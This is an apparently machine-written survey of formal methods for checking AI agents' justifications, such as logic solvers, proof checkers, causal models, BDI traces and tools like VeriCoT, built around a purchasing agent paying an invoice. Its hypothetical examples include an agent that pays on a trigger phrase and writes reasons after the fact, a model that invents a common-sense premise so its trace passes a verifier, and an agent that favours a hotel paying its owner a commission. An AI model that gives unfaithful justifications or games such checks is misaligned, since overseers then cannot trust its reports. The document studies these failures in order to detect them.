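# Formal justifications for AI agent actions: what logical and causal reasoning traces can certify

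## What it means to justify an agent's action

An AI agent is a software system that works through a task in steps, choosing each step based on the results of earlier ones. Most current agents combine a large language model with a runtime, the program that carries out the actions specified in the model's output. People and companies use agents to pay bills, book travel, send documents and change records. They usually want some assurance that each step was right, but approving every step by hand removes much of the benefit of delegating. Some researchers therefore propose that agents justify each action in a form that another program can check. The justification may be a derivation from written rules, a mathematical proof, a model of causes and effects, or a structured record of reasons.

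How much such a check can establish depends on what justifying an action means. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), a philosophical paper on machine ethics, quotes a survey according to which a justification gives the reason why a decision is good but need not explain how the agent reached it. In this sense, a clerk can justify paying an invoice by pointing out that it was due, whatever the clerk's actual reasoning was.

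### Actions and reasoning traces

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write an agent's run as a sequence

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

where s is the agent's internal state at a given step, a the action it takes and o the observation that comes back. An action is a step by which the agent affects something outside itself. In practice it mostly takes the form of a tool call, a structured request such as pay(invoice, 250), which names a function and its arguments and which the runtime then executes.

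An agent often produces a reasoning trace alongside its actions, a recorded sequence of statements that it gives as its reasoning. A trace in ordinary language is called a chain of thought. Unlike the runtime's log of calls and results, the trace is the agent's own account of itself. Chaduvula and colleagues point out that such self-reports can differ from what drove the behaviour, and they recommend linking each stated intention to the call, result and change of state that followed, so that mismatches are visible.

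### The invoice

Suppose a company gives a purchasing agent a budget of 2,000 euros. The agent has already committed 1,700. A supplier now sends an invoice for 250 euros, and the bank may add a fee of up to 40. The company's rules allow a payment if the supplier is on the approved list, if someone has confirmed delivery, and if the total, fees included, stays within the budget. The agent decides to pay and gives this justification:

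*The supplier is on the approved list. The warehouse has confirmed delivery. Commitments stand at 1,700 euros; the invoice adds 250 and the fee at most 40, so the total is at most 1,990 euros. The payment is within the rules.*

Formalisation, the translation of such statements into logical formulas, might give the following, where i is the invoice, s the supplier, c the sum already committed, a the amount of the invoice and f the fee:

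```
Rule:        Approved(s) ∧ Delivered(i) ∧ ∀f (0 ≤ f ≤ 40 → c + a + f ≤ 2000)  →  MayPay(i)
Facts:       Approved(s),  Delivered(i),  c = 1700,  a = 250
Conclusion:  MayPay(i)
```

The sign ∧ stands for "and", → for "if … then", and ∀f for "for every value of f".

Small choices in translating a rule into a formula can change which payments are permitted. The prose rule requires the total to stay within the budget whatever the fee, but a careless translator might write that *some* fee between 0 and 40 euros keeps it there. Both versions hold for the present invoice, but only the careless one holds for an invoice of 270 euros, where the total is 1,970 with no fee and 2,010 with the full fee. The careless formula therefore permits a payment that could exceed the budget. Translation accuracy is how well a formula keeps the meaning of the original sentence, and correct deduction afterwards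 cannot make up for a lack of it.

The conclusion is also only a permission. A *pro tanto* reason is a consideration that favours an action but that other considerations may outweigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but will embarrass someone, which is a reason not to. The company might have good grounds to hold the last 300 euros for a more urgent purchase. The three rules don't cover those grounds, so the derivation is still valid.

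### Logical justification

A logical justification shows that the action follows from rules and facts. The central notion is validity. An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, which logicians write as

Γ ⊨ φ

with Γ for the set of premises and φ for the conclusion. Validity concerns only the connection between the two. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are also true:

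Γ ⊨ φ, and every member of Γ is true.

(Logicians also call a whole proof system sound when everything provable in it is valid. That is a property of the system, and an argument inside a sound system can still start from a false premise.)

Two kinds of program can test validity. A solver is a program that decides, where it can, whether a set of formulas is consistent; Z3 is the usual example. To test the agent's argument, one hands the solver the premises together with the *negation* of the conclusion:

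Γ ∧ ¬φ is unsatisfiable.

If no assignment of values makes all of these true at once, the conclusion follows. If one does, the solver can return it as a counterexample, such as a case where the supplier is on the list, the total fits and nobody has confirmed delivery. A solver may also stop without an answer on hard formulas.

A proof checker does less, and for that reason it is easier to trust. It takes a statement together with a proof, a derivation set out in full, and goes through the steps:

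check(φ, π) = accept or reject

where π is the proof. It does not have to find anything. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, build a system in which an agent must attach a proof to every tool call, an idea they take from proof-carrying code, where a program arrives with a proof of its own safety. They compare the division of labour to a puzzle: solving it may be hard, but checking a finished solution is easy, so the untrusted agent does the solving and a small trusted program does the checking.

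Either program needs something to check the action against. This is the specification, the formal statement of what must hold. A travel contract that Ciliberto and colleagues use as their example has a budget clause very like the company's, and in their notation it reads

x.spent ≤ 2000

where x is the recorded state of the task and "spent" counts commitments, with fees. From the specification and a description of what the payment tool does, one obtains the obligation, the particular statement that someone must prove before this particular payment may run. For the budget rule it is ∀f (0 ≤ f ≤ 40 → 1700 + 250 + f ≤ 2000). The proof is a line of arithmetic, since the largest case is 1,990.

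### Causal justification

A causal justification shows that certain factors made the difference to what happened, whereas a derivation does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* dates the modern debate about explanation from the deductive-nomological model, whose most influential defender was Carl Hempel. Under this model, explaining an event means deducing it from laws and particular facts. Henry Kyburg, Wesley Salmon and others objected with cases like this one. Someone makes magical gestures over a spoonful of salt and puts it in water. All salt hexed this way dissolves in water; this salt was hexed and put in water; therefore it dissolved. The argument is valid and its premises are true, yet the hexing had nothing to do with the result. Likewise, adding the irrelevant premise "the invoice arrived on a Tuesday" to the agent's argument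 would leave it valid.

To keep idle factors out, one needs a way of asking what would have happened otherwise. A structural causal model provides it. In the account of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), such a model consists of a set of variables and a set of equations, each of which describes how one variable depends on its immediate causes. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a model of the purchasing agent might be

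```
Total  = Committed + Amount + Fee
Within = 1 if Total ≤ 2000, otherwise 0
Pay    = Approved × Delivered × Within
```

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation and leaving all the others as they were. In the usual notation,

do(Within = 0)

removes the second line and puts the value 0 in its place. Solving the equations again gives Pay = 0, while Total, taking the full fee, remains 1,990. The change runs forward to the effects of a variable and leaves its causes alone.

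These equations describe an agent that follows the company's rules, but the actual agent may not follow them. A second agent might pay whenever an invoice contains the words "pay today", so that its equation is Pay = Urgent. If the present invoice meets all three rules and also contains those words, both models give Pay = 1, and both agents may write the same justification. We can tell them apart only by changing the inputs. If we set Delivered to 0, the first agent does not pay, but the second still does.

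A single record can be designed to hold both sorts of justification. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) represents a justified action as a tuple ⟨cmd, A_alt, R, CF⟩: the command, the alternatives the robot considered, the rationale for the choice, and a set of conditions under which the choice would have been different. If a robot halts in front of a pedestrian, CF is meant to specify what would have made it continue. But these conditions are themselves claims that somebody has to test against the robot.

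### Four questions about a justification

A person who reads an agent's justification may want to know any of the following:

1. Is the record authentic?
2. Does the conclusion follow from the premises?
3. Are the premises true?
4. Did these reasons produce the action?

A yes to one of these questions does not establish a yes to the next. The mistake is easy to make because a convincing answer to any of them makes the whole record seem reliable.

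**Authenticity.** A record is authentic if it comes from the writer it names and nobody has altered it since. Digital signatures can establish this because they let anyone confirm that the holder of a particular secret key signed exactly these bytes. They establish little else. *PCM* (2026), which sets out a protocol for messages between agents, points out that an agent signing its own results with its own key can mark them however it likes. It therefore matters who wrote the record. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) describes an invented case in which a firm's agent emails a document to a press address. The agent's own log contains a confirmation under a user's name, but the separate server that issues permissions has no confirmation covering the email. The log entry is genuine, but it shows only that the chat interface registered a confirmation. Signatures also can't reveal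 omissions. They protect the entries that exist, and Zhao notes that no field in a log can reveal an event that nobody wrote down. A receipt from another service, such as one that received a payment, helps with the problem of agents reporting on themselves, since the agent's record is no longer the only evidence. It helps less with omissions. *Notarized Agents* (2026), which proposes a scheme for such receipts, acknowledges that an empty log looks the same whether the agent did nothing or acted where no participating service could observe it.

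Now suppose the purchasing agent's signed and unaltered record reads, "The supplier is approved and the total is within budget, so the payment is within the rules." The record is authentic, but its conclusion does not follow, because the rules also require confirmed delivery and the record does not mention delivery.

With the missing premise restored, the argument is valid. But suppose another department ordered paper for 60 euros this morning and the ledger does not show it yet. True commitments are then 1,760 euros, and the payment brings them to 2,010 before any fee. Every step of the derivation is still correct, and a solver or proof checker will still accept it, because it checks the recorded state. Fidelity to the world, which requires the recorded state to match the real situation, is a separate property. Ciliberto and colleagues state that their guarantees depend on the tools' descriptions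 of the world, and they assign each such assumption to a party responsible for it.

Philosophers would disagree about whether the agent was justified in paying the invoice. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Bernard Williams, a man orders a gin and tonic, is given a glass of petrol and ice, and reasonably believes it is what he ordered. Objectivists hold that he has no reason to drink it because only the facts count, while perspectivists hold that his belief gives him one. A justification based on what the agent believed is enough for an investigator checking whether the agent handled its information properly, but an accountant who wants to know whether the company is over budget needs the facts.

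Suppose the ledger is up to date, the delivery is real and the supplier is on the list. The agent's argument for paying is now sound, but it may have played no part in the payment if the agent pays whenever it reads "pay today" and composes its reasons to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, in which a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce childhood obesity, which is a good reason for it, but the ministers introduce it because some of them own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Donald Davidson made the general point in 1963, in a passage quoted in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004). Someone can have a good reason for doing something, and do it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". Davidson concluded that the reason for which a person acts must be a cause of the action. *Donald Herbert Davidson*,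 in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that on his view nothing else could distinguish the reason we acted on from the other reasons we had.

An AI agent's stated reasons are faithful if they describe what produced its action. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they combined to guide the decision. They add that logically correct steps may have nothing to do with what led to the conclusion, and there is now considerable experimental evidence that language models' stated reasons can mislead in this way. A faithful explanation can still rest on a false belief. For example, an agent that makes a bad payment because it relied on a forged delivery note, and reports this, has explained its action faithfully.

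Causation alone may not be enough. Davidson himself described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that he could loosen his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His want and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go *for* that reason. Similarly, a mention of the budget in an agent's trace could affect the payment by some route other than the comparison with 2,000 euros that the trace describes. The definition from Barez and colleagues therefore covers both what the factors were and how they combined.

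Ciliberto and colleagues roughly hold that an agent's motives don't matter as long as every payment has to pass a check, which seems right for whatever the specification covers. In their travel example, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agent's owner a commission. The system refuses because the hotel has no qualifying rating, without detecting the commission or needing to. But if the hotel had met the required rating and fitted the budget, the same call would have run with the same motive behind it. Similarly, when two approved suppliers both deliver and fit the budget, either choice has a sound justification, but the rules don't address why the agent prefers one.

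## Agents that compute their actions from explicit reasons

An agent that pays whenever it reads "pay today" can still write a sound justification, because one part of it chooses the payment and another part composes the reasons. In some designs, most of them older than language models, the agent instead computes its action from the reasons. A designer writes rules and facts in a formal language, and an interpreter, a program that executes such text, tests the rules against the facts and carries out the action that the successful rule prescribes. If the interpreter logs its tests as it makes them, the log is a record of how the agent chose the action.

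### From beliefs to a payment

The best-known design of this kind is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are stored facts, which may be false. Its desires are goals, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to and is carrying out. Programmers often write such agents in AgentSpeak, a language in which a plan consists of a triggering event, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a list of steps. A purchasing agent that follows the company's rules might look like this:

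```
Beliefs:  invoice(i,s,250).  approved(s).  delivered(i).  committed(1700).

p1  +!settle(I) : not delivered(I)
        <- ask_warehouse(I).

p2  +!settle(I) : delivered(I) & invoice(I,S,A) & approved(S)
                  & committed(C) & C + A + 40 <= 2000
        <- pay(I,A);  -+committed(C + A + 40).

p3  +!settle(I) : true
        <- refer_to_manager(I).
```

Capital letters are variables. The trigger +!settle(I) fires when the agent acquires the goal of settling invoice I. The condition follows the colon, and the steps follow the arrow. "Not delivered(I)" holds when the agent has no belief that the goods arrived. The last step of p2 replaces the figure for commitments with a new one. The total rises with the fee, so only the largest fee needs testing.

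When the goal arrives, the interpreter collects the plans whose trigger matches, keeps those whose condition holds, and starts on the first of them. For the present invoice its log would read:

```
1  goal      settle(i)
   test p1   not delivered(i)                                      fails
   test p2   delivered(i), approved(s), 1700 + 250 + 40 <= 2000    holds
   test p3   true                                                  holds
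   select    p2  (p3 in reserve)
2  action    pay(i,250)                                            succeeds
3  update    committed(1700) becomes committed(1990)
```

If we delete delivered(i) from the beliefs and rerun the program, the agent asks the warehouse instead of paying, because the tests in the log are the ones that determine its action.

Existing interpreters can be extended to produce such logs. In *The Secret Life of Traces*, Ancona, Daoui and colleagues extended Jason, a widely used interpreter for AgentSpeak, to record the agent's beliefs, plans, perceptions and selections in each cycle. Recording need not disturb the agent. In *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*, Koeman et al. (2017) found that the same tests succeeded or failed with and without their tracing mechanism.

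### Answering "why did you do that?"

A full log is too long for most readers, who usually want to know about a single action. Winikoff (2017), in *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions*, defines an answer as an earlier point in the run where there was a choice, and where a different choice would not have led to the action. To find such points, one walks back from the action to the goal that set its plan going. In simplified notation, the answer for a step S is

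why(S) = !t ∧ G ∧ ¬G₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Gₖ ∧ ok(S₁) ∧ … ∧ ok(Sₘ)

Here !t is the arrival of the goal, G the condition of the selected plan, G₁ to Gₖ the conditions of the plans before it, and S₁ to Sₘ the steps that had to succeed before S. For the payment, the answer is that the goal settle(i) arrived, p2's condition held, and p1's did not. No step came before the payment, so the list S₁ to Sₘ is empty. The invoice's arrival date cannot be part of the answer, because no plan tests for it.

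The user can then ask about any part of the answer. If the user asks, "Why did you believe delivered(i)?", the agent traces that belief back to the message from the warehouse. The questions end when they reach a goal that a person gave the agent.

Winikoff adapted the method from the Whyline, a tool by Ko and Myers that cut debugging time by a factor of eight among users of the programming language Alice. *The "Why did you do that?" Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) extends the work on debugging agents to explanations for people who use robots but don't program them.

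Conditions alone cannot explain why an agent chose one of two available options, such as two approved suppliers within budget. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, therefore adds "valuings", which are recorded preferences between options. In its example, an agent can get poor coffee free from a kitchen, get better coffee from a colleague's office if she is in, or buy very good coffee from a shop. If asked why it went to the shop, the agent can answer that it had money, the colleague was out, and it preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's. In a survey of 109 people, explanations that combined beliefs with preferences were one of the two kinds that respondents ranked highest.

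However, an explanation can report such a preference only if one exists. Jason takes the first applicable plan in the file. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues), a recent explanation system for AgentSpeak, therefore generates a preference only where the program contains further information about one. If the purchasing agent uses one supplier because that supplier's plan comes first in the file, the accurate explanation is the order of the plans, which may be accidental.

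AgentSpeaX also attaches a time to every reason, because an agent may perform the same action many times. In the paper's case study, a cleaning robot picks up garbage at time 2, and the explanation includes the beliefs that there was garbage at time 2 and that there was none at time 1. The system leaves out unknown preconditions, which its designers argue makes explanations less detailed but never wrong. An incomplete explanation still does not meet Barez and colleagues' definition of faithfulness, which requires all the causally important factors.

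People who ask why an agent did something often have an alternative in mind. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses that alternative to filter the explanation. In the coffee example, the full answer to "why did you get your own staff card?" has six parts, including the colleague's absence and a preference for kitchen coffee over the shop's. The answer to "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?" keeps only two of them, that the agent had a card and that it preferred using its own. *Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari) looks for the event that ruled the alternative out. In its example, a household robot orders beer online when its owner expected it to take one from the fridge. The method finds the plan that would have fetched the beer, compares its conditions with those of the plan that ran, and returns the moment when the robot stopped believing that the fridge contained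 beer.

It is less clear whether such answers help people. Winikoff showed 104 people the behaviour of a pancake robot and a rescue drone, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. Median trust in the pancake robot, on a five-point scale, was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. Neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received no explanation. Software generated both kinds of explanation from the same plans, so the difference in trust came from how much the explanations included, not from how well they matched the agent's choice.

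### Checking a plan before acting

A BDI agent picks from plans that a programmer has already written. In classical planning, the agent works out a sequence of actions for itself from a model of what each action does. The model lists an action's preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and its effects. Suppose the warehouse has not yet confirmed delivery, and the planner proposes

confirm_delivery(i); pay(i,250)

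A plan validator goes through the actions in order, starting from the recorded state. It checks the preconditions of the confirmation, then adds delivered(i) to the state. Next it checks the preconditions of the payment, which now hold, marks the invoice as paid and raises commitments to 1,990 euros. Finally, it checks whether the resulting state meets the goal. If the payment came first, the validator would stop there, because delivered(i) would not yet be in the state.

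Belle (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, gives the logic behind this kind of check. A plan δ achieves a goal φ if

Σ₀ ∧ Σ_dyn ⊨ [δ]φ

where Σ₀ describes the initial state, Σ_dyn contains the axioms about actions, and [δ]φ means that φ holds after δ. Precondition axioms specify when each action can run. Successor-state axioms specify when each fact changes. For the invoice, one of them might be

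□[a]Paid(x) ≡ ∃y (a = pay(x,y)) ∨ Paid(x)

The sign □ means "after any sequence of actions". After any further action a, an invoice is paid if and only if a was a payment of that invoice or the invoice was already paid. The axiom also determines what an action leaves unchanged, so confirming a delivery cannot make a paid invoice unpaid.

In a valid plan without superfluous steps, every step has a reason: it either achieves part of the goal or makes a later step possible. However, the validator does not check for superfluous steps, so it would accept a plan with a harmless extra action. It also works the same way whether the planner searched systematically or a language model guessed. Several plans may be valid, and explaining why the agent chose one over another requires more information, such as a stated objective function that the planner had to minimise. Planning with validation therefore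 explains less about the agent's choice than the BDI log, which records the selection.

The validator also takes the initial state as given, even if the ledger lacks the morning's order of paper. Belle discusses research on model reconciliation, in which a user corrects an agent's incomplete or false model. Here the user would add the missing order to the ledger. Rechecking the plan against the old ledger would not reveal that the order was missing.

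### Tracing behaviour back to a request

Belle's notation is a variant of the situation calculus, a logic in which a situation is a history of actions. Because the logic represents this history, one can ask which earlier action brought about a result. *Explaining Agent Behaviour via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Rostamigiv and Khan, 2023) builds on an account in which an action causes a result if it makes the result true and no later action undoes it. Earlier actions that made that action possible count as indirect causes.

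Rostamigiv and Khan extend this to motives. An action explains a result if it caused the result, or if it caused the intention behind another action that explains the result. In their example, a controller warns a rescue drone of a thunderstorm on its usual route and asks it to visit a different location. The drone's flight explains why it visited that location, and so does the controller's request, which gave it the intention to go there. A similar request to a second drone does not explain the first drone's visit. In the same way, a manager's instruction to settle the invoice would help explain the payment, but the company's three rules do not include that reason.

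The method's weak point is how it infers the intention behind an agent's action, which Rostamigiv and Khan leave to a "black-box" module. With a BDI agent, one could read the intention from the log. With other agents, the explanation depends on the module's inference, and a wrong inference would produce a formally correct explanation of a motive the agent never had. The framework also assumes that actions have certain, fully observable effects, that their order is known, and that agents always adopt the goals others request.

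### When a language model writes the program

A language model can do much of the work of writing these rules and models. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lyu and colleagues had a language model translate a question into a symbolic program, such as Python code or a planning problem, which a deterministic solver then ran to obtain the answer. The trace is faithful from program to answer because the solver computes the answer by running the program. But an opaque model still does the translation, and it may even arrive at an answer first and then write a program that yields it.

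Researchers have since divided the work in BDI agents the same way. ChatBDI (2025) uses a language model for conversation and a BDI program for reasoning. In other recent agents, the language model also generates the plans. Winikoff and colleagues, who reviewed this work, warn that this may weaken traceability because generated plans lack a stable symbolic structure.

The trace does not explain why the purchasing program contains an error. Suppose a language model wrote the program and omitted delivered(I) from p2, perhaps because p1 already seems to catch undelivered goods. The program handles the present invoice the same way with or without that condition. But an invoice could arrive for undelivered goods while the warehouse's server is down. Under the semantics that Winikoff defined in 2017, when a plan fails, the interpreter tries the next plan whose condition held when the goal arrived.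 So p1 fails, the interpreter tries the faulty p2, and the agent pays. If asked why, the agent would answer that the supplier was approved, that the total was within budget, and that it had tried and failed to ask the warehouse. These facts are all true and all led to the payment, but they do not explain why p2 lacked the condition.

The same limit appears when a learned model chooses the actions directly. Ancona and colleagues trained a neural network to guide a BDI agent between the rooms of a virtual office. The agent's symbolic beliefs specify which rooms are adjacent, and the system gives every impossible move a value of minus infinity so that the network can never select it. For the remaining moves, the log can hold the network's estimates of future reward. An explainer can accurately report that the agent went left because left had the higher estimate, but this does not explain why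 the network produced that estimate.

Even so, these designs reduce what one has to trust. Anyone who knows AgentSpeak can find the missing condition by reading three plans, but nobody can find a comparable flaw by reading a neural network's weights. The corrected program can then handle every later invoice. The advantage shrinks if the model writes a new program for each task, because each program then needs its own review. It shrinks further if a model also supplies the beliefs, for instance by reading delivery notes and recording delivered(i) when it classifies them as genuine.

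This approach remains largely untested on open-ended work. The demonstrations involve fetching coffee or beer, making pancakes, clearing garbage from a grid and moving between rooms. For the AgentSpeaX case study, Winikoff and colleagues translated the agent's run into the explainer's format by hand. Ancona and colleagues describe their components as proofs of concept that they have not yet integrated.

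Open-ended tasks also involve facts that the program has no terms to represent. Suppose the supplier adds a note that some of the goods arrived damaged and that the company may deduct 80 euros. The purchasing program has no term for damage, so every condition of p2 still holds and the agent pays the full 250 euros. The interpreter never reaches p3, the plan for unusual cases. To handle the note, a designer must either have anticipated damaged goods or use a learned model to interpret the note and determine how it affects the payment.

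## Checking stated reasons with logic solvers

A language-model agent usually gives its reasons in ordinary sentences, and no interpreter computes its action from them. Several research groups have tried to check these sentences with a solver. A language model translates each statement in the reasoning trace into a formula, and the solver tests whether the formula follows from the statements before it. The solver's deductions are reliable, but the formulas and many of the premises come from a language model and may be wrong.

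### One step at a time

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, set out a method that goes through a chain of thought step by step. It keeps a set K of statements established so far, which is empty at the start. For the i-th step, a language model writes a formula Fᵢ. The solver, Z3, then runs up to two tests:

```
K ⊨ ¬Fᵢ    the step contradicts what is established
K ⊨ Fᵢ     the step follows from what is established
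```

A contradictory step goes on a list of errors and stays out of K, while a step that follows joins K. Many steps do neither, because they rely on facts from a document or from common sense that the trace leaves out. VeriCoT then prompts the language model for a supporting premise Pᵢ, which must meet two conditions:

```
K ⊭ ¬Pᵢ          the premise is consistent with what is established
K ∪ {Pᵢ} ⊨ Fᵢ    with the premise added, the step follows
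```

If the premise meets both conditions, it and the step are added to K. A step counts as ungrounded if the model finds no such premise, and as untranslatable if the model cannot write a formula for it. A trace passes when every step follows from a consistent set of premises.

The translator adds terms to its vocabulary as it works through the trace. In an example from Feng and colleagues, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and a rule grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent. When the trace reaches "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023", the vocabulary has a term for birth year but none for age, so the model declares one and translates the sentence again. The step still doesn't follow, because nothing connects age with birth year. The model then adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.

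It is easy to misjudge what such a formula rules out. The premise only limits Charlie's age to at most 18, so it would be consistent with a step that put his age at "at most 15". Feng and colleagues write that the premise would contradict that step, but by their own definitions the step would be ungrounded, not contradictory.

In an optional final stage, another call to a language model checks the premises. For a premise attributed to a document, the model reads the document and judges whether the premise comes from it. For a common-sense premise, the model judges only whether it is acceptable in context.

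### Three traces for one invoice

Suppose the purchasing agent gives its reasons for paying the 250-euro invoice in five steps, which a model translates as follows:

```
1  The supplier is on the approved list.            Approved(s)
2  The warehouse has confirmed delivery.            Delivered(i)
3  Commitments are 1,700; the invoice is for 250.   c = 1700 ∧ a = 250
4  With the fee, the total is at most 1,990.        ∀f (0 ≤ f ≤ 40 → c + a + f ≤ 1990)
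5  The payment is within the rules.                 MayPay(i)
```

The first three steps don't follow from anything, so the model finds premises for them in the supplier list, the warehouse's message, the ledger and the invoice. Step 4 follows from step 3 by arithmetic. Step 5 follows once the premises include the company's payment rule. The trace passes, and the user receives a list of the premises and their sources.

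In a second trace, step 4 is "With the full fee, the total is 1,960", which translates to c + a + 40 = 1960. Step 3 already implies a total of 1,990, so the solver finds a contradiction and VeriCoT rejects the trace. But step 5 follows from the other steps, and the company may pay. A failed check shows a fault in the reasoning or its translation, but the action may still be right.

In a third case, the warehouse has sent no message and the trace leaves out step 2. MayPay(i) then doesn't follow, even with the payment rule among the premises. VeriCoT prompts the model for a premise that would let the conclusion follow, and the model might generate "Suppliers send invoices only after delivering the goods". Nothing in K contradicts this. The AgentSpeak program would have treated the missing delivery record as a "no" and queried the warehouse, but in first-order logic a missing fact could be either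 true or false. The solver therefore accepts the premise, Delivered(i) follows from it, and the trace passes.

Only the judge could still reject this trace. If the model had claimed that the warehouse confirmed delivery, the judge could have looked for the message and found none. But the model presented its premise as common sense, which needs no source, so the judge may well accept it. VeriCoT still improves on the original trace by stating the assumption that the original trace left out, so a manager who reads the list of premises could spot the problem.

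### How many traces pass

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, on three datasets. ProofWriter contains small sets of artificial facts and rules, BioASQ contains biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA contains questions about tax law. All figures below are percentages, and the last column is calculated from their results.

| Questions | Correct answers overall | Traces that pass | Correct answers among passing traces | Correct answers among failing traces |
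|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 75.8 | 45.2 | 94.1 | 61 |
| BioASQ | 81.4 | 25.3 | 84.3 | 80 |
| SARA | 80.0 | 15.2 | 87.0 | 79 |

Passing the solver's check is good evidence that a trace's answer is correct on ProofWriter, whose sentences are already close to formal logic. It is weaker evidence in tax law and almost no evidence in biomedicine. Most traces in those two fields fail the check, though the failed traces usually have correct answers.

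Earlier methods passed fewer traces. Explanation-Refiner passed the most on ProofWriter, 14.8%, and none passed more than 7% on the other two sets. When Feng and colleagues stopped VeriCoT from generating premises, its pass rates fell to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%. Nearly all its passes therefore depend on premises that a model supplied, as in the third invoice trace.

The model judge traced between 87% and 96% of the document-based premises to their source and found between 84% and 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable. The acceptance rate for common-sense premises was lowest in tax law.

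Feng and colleagues also returned the errors to the model and let it revise its reasoning. Without the judge's feedback, pass rates rose by between 8 and 15 percentage points, to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and rose by 0.6 and 1.4 on the other two datasets, so the revisions mostly put the same answers into a form that passed.

### Checking earlier, checking less, or checking by other means

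VeriCoT checks a finished trace, by which time an agent may have acted on it. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, check each step as the model writes it. The model must state each step in three parts: the facts it uses, any background assumptions, and a conclusion q. The solver tests whether q follows from the first two parts. LogicTrack then gives the step a score:

score = λ · G + (1 − λ) · V

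G is 1 if the facts come from the problem, the assumptions are acceptable and all of them can be true together, and 0 otherwise. V is 1 if the conclusion follows, 0 if the solver refutes it or the formula is unusable, and a value between 0 and 1 if the solver can't decide. When the score or the running average falls below a threshold, the model receives the error log and rewrites the trace from that step.

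The score is a weighted sum, so a valid deduction from an invented premise still gets 1 − λ. The third invoice trace could therefore pass or fail, depending on how the designers set λ and the thresholds.

Hu and colleagues compared LogicTrack with ordinary chain of thought on eight question-answering and inference benchmarks, using seven models. On the tax-law questions, LogicTrack reduced the share of GPT-4o-mini's steps that failed the check from 32.6% to 10.8% and raised its accuracy from 60.3% to 73.2%. On LogiQA, a set of reading and logic questions, it reduced the model's share of failed steps from 46.3% to 16.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 61.9% to 54.6%. Across all models, benchmarks and measures, LogicTrack did better than ordinary chain of thought in 133 of 168 comparisons.

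It is also unclear how much of the gain in accuracy comes from logic. Hu and colleagues tested each half of the score alone on the tax-law questions. With only G, which requires no proof of the conclusion, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 52.9% to 64.0%, slightly above the full system's 63.6%. With only V, it rose to 62.5%. Since either half alone produced most of the improvement, some of it may come from the model getting another attempt.

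Many steps contain a calculation that a program can check and a judgement that it can't. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, handle the two separately. They compile the trace into a series of states, each of which gives the current values of the variables. For the invoice, one transition might be

```
state before:  committed = 1700, amount = 250, fee = 40
compute:       total = committed + amount + fee
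state after:   total = 1990
```

A program evaluates the expression and compares the result with the recorded state. It also checks that no step relies on a later one, and that conditions such as total ≤ 2000 hold in every state where the trace has set the total. A language model audits the remaining steps, including deductions, one at a time. So the program would check the arithmetic above, but a language model would decide whether the payment rule applies.

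One feature of VeryTrace addresses the problem in the third invoice trace. A model extracts the facts and constraints from the user's request before it sees the reasoning, so it can't choose them to suit the conclusion. Zhong and colleagues found that extracting these first, rather than translating everything at once, raised success on small robot-planning tasks from 88.4% to 94.7%, and on a mathematics competition from 86.7% to 90.0%, which is one more problem out of 30. It slightly lowered accuracy on questions about family relationships.

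With the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next-80B, VeryTrace solved 89.3% of 300 planning tasks in which a simulated robot had to reach a target in a grid. The same model solved 60.3% with a plain chain of thought and 70.0% with the better of two baselines that use prompts to check the reasoning. On questions about family relationships, VeryTrace scored 70.0%, about the same as the best baseline's 70.3%. The lack of improvement fits the design, since those questions require little calculation. Zhong and colleagues' main results measure correct answers, not the share of traces that passed. VeryTrace also helped the weaker Llama-3.3-70B a great deal, but the Qwen model did the translating and auditing in those tests, so a stronger model's advice may explain part of the gain.

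*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the translation problem by restricting what the model may write. Its main tests are logic puzzles in which, for example, each person has a different pet and a different house. The model makes one claim at a time in a fixed format, such as "Alice, pet, Cat". For each person and attribute, a program keeps the set of values still possible. It rejects the claim if Cat is no longer in Alice's set of possible pets. Otherwise, it reduces that set to Cat and removes Cat from everyone else's. If this leaves another person with only one possible pet, the program assigns that pet too, and continues until nothing changes. If any set becomes empty, there is a contradiction.

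The program can check every claim in such a trace, but its test is weaker than VeriCoT's. Usmanova and colleagues point out that a claim only has to be consistent with earlier claims and need not be entailed by the clues. In the notation above, the test requires K ⊭ ¬F but not K ⊨ F. A purchasing agent held to this test could assert Delivered(i) without any evidence, as long as nothing ruled it out.

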